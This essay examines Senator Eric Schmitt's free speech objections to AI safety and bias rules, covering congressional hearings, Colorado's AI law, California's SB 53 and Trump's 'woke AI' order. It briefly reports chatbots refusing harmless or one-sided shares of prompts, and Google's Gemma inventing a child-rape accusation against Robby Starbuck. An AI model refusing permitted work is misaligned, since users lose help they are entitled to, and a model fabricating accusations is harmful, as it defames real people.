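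The Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* (Loesel, 2025) reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. All hundred senators voted, so Schmitt must have voted for the amendment.

The vote is weak evidence of Schmitt's views, because Cruz, who wrote the provision, also voted to remove it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor of the amendment, presented the result as a defense of state consumer protection laws and said states could fight deepfakes. A senator could equally have voted for the amendment to protect a grant.

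Schmitt has made no known public statement on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, although many of the rules his allies call censorship are state laws. Cruz's October statement listed California, Colorado and New York. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

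### ChatGPT's one-word answers

On September 10 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified about the AI Action Plan before a subcommittee that included Schmitt. This time Schmitt raised political bias in the models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) records him saying that many popular models use Wikipedia to help judge which news outlets to trust. He called Wikipedia "a hellscape of left-wing propaganda" and said it gives CNN and MSNBC its highest rating.

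He then read answers that his staff had got from ChatGPT within the previous hour. The answers were yes to whether children should receive gender-affirming care, whether such care is safe, whether children should be given LGBTQ books as part of their curriculum, and whether masks are effective at preventing the spread of COVID-19. The answers were no to whether God is real and whether COVID was made in a lab.

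Some of these answers are poor. Nobody has established where the virus came from, so a flat no overstates what is known, and a chatbot shouldn't claim to settle whether God exists. But most of the prompts required a yes or a no, so the model couldn't express doubt. Schmitt later objected to models "definitively giving answers", though his staff had asked for definitive answers. Six answers from one model in one sitting are also a small sample. A fairer test would put each question several ways to several models, allow full replies, and include questions whose answers conservatives might expect to like. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat who spoke next, said ChatGPT had given her wrong information about herself. She saw the issue as "smart or dumb" rather than "woke or sleepy".

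Schmitt asked Kratsios what the government thought should be done, "whether it is disclosure requirements or audit standards or something". He did not propose a law, but the question is surprising because a year earlier he had described a notice on AI-made political ads as censorship. To audit a chatbot's answers on gender medicine, a federal official would need a standard for the right answer, and that would be a far more intrusive content rule than a label. In the same question, Schmitt mentioned a recent suicide that followed a conversation with a chatbot, which is a concern about harm to users and unrelated to political bias.

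Kratsios answered that the executive branch could use its buying power, citing Trump's order on "woke AI", which covers models that federal agencies buy. Schmitt seemed more comfortable with having as many competing companies as possible, so that people could choose for themselves. He said the Biden administration had tried "to lock in monopolies in exchange for this kind of stuff". Kratsios agreed and said that administration had wanted a handful of developers it could control through NIST standards. Neither man offered evidence of such a plan. Competition fits Schmitt's free speech principles much better than an audit would, because no official has to judge the models' answers.

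### Carr, Kimmel and the October hearings

By the time Schmitt opened the October 8 hearing, Democrats had a recent example of jawboning by a Republican, FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who had sided with Schmitt over AI labels in 2024. In September, Carr objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on ABC. He said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and that companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". Within hours, two large owners of ABC stations dropped the show and ABC suspended it. Kimmel later returned to the air.

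In his opening statement, Schmitt discussed the Biden administration, the technology companies and Europe, but did not mention Carr. Cantwell began her reply by asking, "Where is Chairman Carr?" She argued that persuading companies to enforce their own policies is different from threatening them with retaliation, and said the Supreme Court had rejected the claims against the Biden administration. Schmitt correctly replied that the Court had ruled on standing, not on the merits.

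Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also testified. He had helped represent the National Rifle Association in a Supreme Court case about government coercion. Like the Fifth Circuit, he distinguished persuasion from coercion, and he said the line between them is hard to draw when the official regulates the company. He thought Carr's remarks "seemed to be an attempt at coercion", whether or not they caused the suspension. His written testimony said the FCC might have been able to impose a modest fine for a false statement on a broadcast, but he saw no justification for demanding that the show come off the air.

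Alex Berenson, a journalist whom Twitter banned in 2021, tried to distinguish the two cases. He disliked what Carr did, but said Carr "did it publicly and we can have a debate about it", whereas the Biden White House had secretly contacted companies about individual users. Secrecy makes jawboning harder to detect and to challenge in court. But a public threat from the official who licenses a company's stations is still a threat, and under Volokh's test Carr's remarks are at least as bad as the White House emails. If Schmitt's principle covers those emails, it also covers Carr's remarks. Cruz accepted this and wrote that no official of either party should engage in jawboning.

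Cruz also brought AI policy into the hearing. He said in his statement that the Biden administration had "volun-told" developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech. The claim is Cruz's, not Schmitt's, and it fits the published tests poorly. The AI Safety Institute's November 2024 report on an Anthropic model covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and whether the model's safeguards could be bypassed.

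### Google's search suggestions and the Black George Washington

The committee held its second jawboning hearing on October 29, with executives from Google and Meta. The edited *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) shows Schmitt pressing Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, on several examples from the 2024 campaign. Schmitt said that a search for where to vote for Donald Trump showed nothing, while the same search for Kamala Harris brought up a polling place. He also said that typing "President Donald" produced suggestions such as Donald Duck, and that a search for the attempt on Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, brought up nothing.

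Erickson said he wasn't aware of the first example and that Google did not manipulate its results politically. On the assassination attempt, he began to explain that Google predicts searches from past ones and that suggesting an assassination attempt before it happened would have been irresponsible. Schmitt cut him off and said Google had not treated other attacks, including the one on Charlie Kirk, that way.

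Google had given better answers in 2024. It said its polling-place box appeared for "Harris" because Harris is also a county in Texas, and that "Vance", the name of Trump's running mate and of a county in North Carolina, triggered it too. It blamed the missing Butler suggestions on an outdated safeguard against predicting political violence, and the "President Donald" suggestions on a bug that also affected the names of other presidents. Google was explaining its own mistakes, but anyone could easily test the explanation about counties. The other two faults affected the suggestions that appear as a person types, and people could still run the full search and get results.

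Schmitt then asked, "Was George Washington Black?" Erickson said no. Schmitt asked why Gemini, Google's AI model, had produced a picture of a Black George Washington. Erickson called it a mistake in an early version and said Google had taken the product down and fixed it before releasing it again.

The error dates from February 2024. Google had tuned Gemini to show people of various backgrounds, so that a request for a picture of a doctor, for example, would not always produce a white man. In its apology, the company said it had failed to account for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong, such as historical ones. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people for several months. Conservatives could fairly call the deliberate preference for diversity behind the images a political choice, but nothing in Google's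 account or in Schmitt's questions ties it to a request from an official.

Schmitt said a Hoover Institution study showed that Gemini still had "a woke backbone", but he did not name the study. If he meant the best-known one, which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published in May 2025, it supports only part of his point. In that study, about 10,000 Americans rated models' answers to political questions. Respondents from both parties saw most models as leaning left, but they rated Google's models the least slanted overall.

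Even if Gemini were thoroughly biased, that would not be government censorship. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a private company may build a politically slanted product, just as a newspaper may publish slanted coverage. Will Creeley of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, similarly told another senator that social media sites should be free to set their own moderation rules and that his concern was "top-down" government control. Schmitt's best reply is that a court had found Google's search business to be an illegal monopoly, so its users can't easily go elsewhere. That is an argument for antitrust enforcement, which he supports.

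His own questions showed why the distinction matters. When Erickson insisted that Google had made its moderation decisions independently of the Biden White House, Schmitt answered, "You can't have it both ways," and said that in that case the bans on conservatives were Google's own doing. He was correct, and the same reasoning applies to Gemini. His office's press release the next day, *Senator Schmitt Questions Witnesses about the Biden Administration’s Efforts to Censor Conservatives* (2025), left out the exchange about Gemini.

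Schmitt also told Google that until it dealt with its bias it would face an "erosion of trust and hopefully more lawsuits". Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had told the committee that unlawful coercion requires an official with real power to punish and a genuine intent to use it. One senator's hope for lawsuits falls well short of that standard, but it is still pressure from an official about what an AI system says.

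Blackburn went further at the same hearing. Gemma, a smaller Google model, had generated a false accusation of child rape against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, with links to news stories. When Erickson said that language models are known to make things up, she told him, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Within days Google had withdrawn Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, though developers could still use it. The accusation was damaging, and Blackburn had good reason to complain. It was also misinformation, a risk NIST had recommended addressing by checking a model's answers against known facts.

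## Whether AI safety and bias rules control speech

Schmitt has not set out his case about AI rules in one place. The strongest version combines his remarks with those of allies, chiefly *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a staff report that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published in December 2024. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Officials may not censor lawful speech directly. Schmitt says this, and no court disagrees.
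2. Officials have got around that limit by pressing private companies to do the censoring. This was Schmitt's claim in Missouri v. Biden.
3. "Misinformation" and "bias" are elastic words, which officials can stretch to cover opinions they dislike. In his remarks on AI, Schmitt has made this point about misinformation. His allies apply it to rules against bias, and the House investigators extended it to "safety" and "alignment".
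4. AI now stands between people and much of what they read, so whoever shapes the models can shape opinion. Schmitt came close to this in October 2025, when he warned of people handing their thinking over to machines. The House investigators made the point outright.
5. Even voluntary standards can therefore steer what people read, because developers want to please a government that buys their products and could regulate them. Schmitt hinted at this when he complained about NIST's voluntary guidance. Cruz and the House investigators supplied the explanation of why companies would go along.

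Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. The investigators were right that it can affect opinions, since the training that teaches a model to refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas could also teach it to avoid one side of the abortion debate. But their evidence was largely public orders, grants and voluntary commitments. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked sixteen technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI, which suggests that he did not already have emails like the ones in Missouri v. Biden.

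In a paper on CISA, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee warned members considering AI regulators that Congress had created CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security, and that it became "an unaccountable censorship agency". That description is harsher than the evidence supports, but CISA did move from security into forwarding complaints about election posts. An AI agency could also expand beyond its original purpose, which is a reason to write its powers narrowly.

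### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Barthold (2026) argued in *AI and the First Amendment* that it does, and that a model's output is speech rather than conduct. He was then at TechFreedom, a think tank wary of technology regulation, and has since moved to NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies.

Barthold gave his reasons in September at a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). He argued that a chatbot has no rights, but its users have a right to receive information, even from a source without rights. For example, the government can't stop Americans from reading Aristotle, who is dead and was never American. Barthold added that developers also make expressive choices, such as how firmly a model pushes back when a user is wrong. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information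 Center had already told the panel that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that users have speech rights but wondered what the First Amendment has to do with an AI agent that buys the wrong airline ticket.

Courts have not settled whether AI safety and bias rules control speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025, the trial judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

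Schmitt's argument is strongest against content rules. People who post AI-made material are plainly speaking, however courts classify chatbots. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law that let people sue over deceptive AI-made election content. The plaintiff had made a parody of a Kamala Harris ad. A state that can punish "materially deceptive" political videos has to decide which jokes are deceptive, which is the danger Schmitt describes.

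### Colorado's bias law and the xAI lawsuit

Bias rules are harder to judge. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required their developers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, less than three months before it was due to take effect.

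According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech. It also raised interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection claims. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI's lawyers said its chatbot, Grok, would have to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

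This theory is weak for most of what the law covered. If a bank's software gives Black loan applicants lower scores than white applicants with the same finances, the score is part of a decision about a person. Civil rights law already forbids landlords to turn away tenants because of their race, even though landlords use words to do it.

xAI had a better case where the law touched chatbots. The statute exempted systems that merely answer people's questions, but only if an accepted use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. This placed a content rule inside a bias rule. A company that refused to adopt such a policy could not rely on the exemption, although its chatbot would still have to play a substantial part in a covered decision before the law's main duties applied.

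The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, writes that the judge approved the pause within hours, but Andy Jung of TechFreedom, in a June 2026 post for the Washington Legal Foundation, says the court issued the order three days later.

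Jung counts the case as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force, set up in January to challenge state AI laws. It was a win in practice, but the state agreed to the pause and no court accepted the speech claims. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a bill for a narrower replacement law, which Jung expected the governor to sign. They had already postponed the original law once and were preparing to debate changes for a third time when the department intervened, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the law's replacement.

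### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, consists mostly of safety rules. Developers of the most powerful models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and generally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

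Neither law dictates what a model says about political questions. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim about vaccines falls well outside this definition, which also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

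The laws do compel speech, because a company has to publish documents it might prefer to keep private, and this is a real legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to take public positions on controversial subjects. How a company tests whether its AI could help someone make a biological weapon is much less politically charged, and closer to the product facts that governments often make businesses disclose. But a framework also contains judgments about how much risk is acceptable, so a court could still decide that it forces companies to take controversial positions.

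SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A hostile attorney general might use this rule against a company whose scientists sincerely disagree with the state, though the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### The Senate draft on blocking models

The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 would go much further than either state law. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable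 steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

Cruz, who in 2024 called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical", was one of the three main negotiators. He said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cruz is Schmitt's closest ally on censorship, and he therefore seems to think a federal safety rule can be compatible with free speech. Schmitt has no known public position on the draft.

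Whether officials could use the power to control speech depends partly on how the bill defines catastrophic risk, and Stan noted in mid-September that nobody had published the bill's text. A definition limited to weapons and cyberattacks would leave little room for political judgments. If the definition included harm to elections or "social stability", an official could hold back a model because of opinions in its output.

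Even a narrow definition would leave the problem of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it reaches the public. Courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. When the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release, it required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. If the Senate bill instead let officials block a model and left the company to sue, a judge who regarded the model as speech might well strike that part down.

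A more serious danger is that officials could use a safety power to pressure companies over speech. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered an insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. A commerce secretary who could delay a product worth billions of dollars might similarly hint that a review would go faster if the chatbot's answers were more favorable to the president. This is the best reason for someone with Schmitt's views to worry about safety rules, and it would apply even if the tests covered only biology.

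Congress could reduce the risk of censorship by having scientists rather than political appointees run the tests. Cantwell wants the national laboratories to assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological or nuclear weapons. By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Cantwell released her own plan for catastrophic risks in October.

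### Trump's order on "woke AI"

The federal AI policy that deals most openly with viewpoints is "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". It also cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Gemini.

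Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) called the policy "coerced ideological compliance" and compared it to China's control of AI output. It mainly objected that nobody can tell what counts as "ideological bias", so developers would have to guess what the president considers woke. It also warned that a company might lose federal business for trying to stop its hiring software from discriminating, and that small companies would find compliance hardest. xAI later made a similar objection to the vagueness of Colorado's law.

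The administration defends the order by saying it is only choosing what to buy. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. It allows judgments that the user asks for, and lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. Trump said the goal is AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality".

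This defense is stronger than Brookings allowed. An agency may refuse to buy a chatbot that lectures its staff, just as it may choose its own textbooks, and the order does not ban any product. But the Supreme Court has held that the government can't use its money to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for. If a company sells agencies a separate version, the order affects only the government's own tools. If the company keeps the contract by changing the one model it offers everybody, the government has influenced what millions of private users read, by the indirect route the House investigators warned about. Jillian Fisher, Yejin Choi and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that true political neutrality in AI is impossible and can only be approximated, which gives officials considerable room to decide which companies have failed to be neutral.

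### Free speech groups and pressure from both parties

Free speech groups share much of Schmitt's worry, and one of their main examples comes from his old office. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, who had succeeded Schmitt as Missouri's attorney general and taken over Missouri v. Biden, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, describes his letter to OpenAI as a threat to investigate the company for misleading consumers.

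Bailey, who had objected to federal officials pressuring platforms over lawful posts, was now pressuring AI companies over a ranking of presidents, which is a lawful opinion and not a factual claim that a fraud investigator can check. No lawsuit followed, but a threat can influence companies without one. FIRE opposes this kind of pressure whichever party is in power, and it wants federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbot companies, about content moderation.

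Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, took a similar approach in the JAWBONE Act, which they introduced in 2026. It would let people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce, or try to coerce, an AI provider, an online service or a broadcaster into acting against protected speech. R Street Institute's *Common Ground on Censorship* (2026) supports the bill and criticizes both the Biden administration's pressure on platforms and the Trump administration's threats to broadcasters. Plaintiffs would not have to prove that the coercion succeeded, which would remove much of the difficulty that defeated the plaintiffs in Murthy. The bill would also create a public log of officials' contacts with companies. It is better targeted than Schmitt's COLLUDE Act, which doesn't separate persuasion from threats as this bill does.

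In early 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave several chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused about 40 percent of them. None would write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sports, though most would write one in favor. This supports Schmitt's complaint about slanted models, but the researchers blamed the companies' broad and vague policies on hate speech and misinformation. Models have also changed a great deal since then.

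### The AI Safety Institute's new name

No AI safety researcher appears to have answered Schmitt by name. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick alleged censorship when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of the institute suppressing anyone's speech, and he told the center to keep testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

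The meaning of "bias" had already changed at the institute. Under Biden, the institute's research partners had been encouraged to look for models that treated people differently by race, sex or age. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the partners a new agreement, which dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". Schmitt's allies are right that such words can be made to cover different things, and their own side has also done this with "bias".

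In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI measured how often models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It found that they did so about four times as often as American models. The results are useful to buyers, and nobody had to change a model because of them. But a federal agency had to judge which political claims were misleading, and that is much closer to what Schmitt fears than testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

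Safety researchers have mostly explained which dangers they want governments to address, without responding to the charge of censorship. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for governments to assess dangerous capabilities and to be ready to license the most powerful future systems. Most of the dangers they described, such as automated hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, have nothing to do with a model's politics. They also listed "customized mass manipulation", which is harder to separate from politics. Unlike a test of whether a model can talk people out of their savings, a test of whether it can change their votes might raise a question of viewpoint if the government then decided which kinds of persuasion a company had to prevent.
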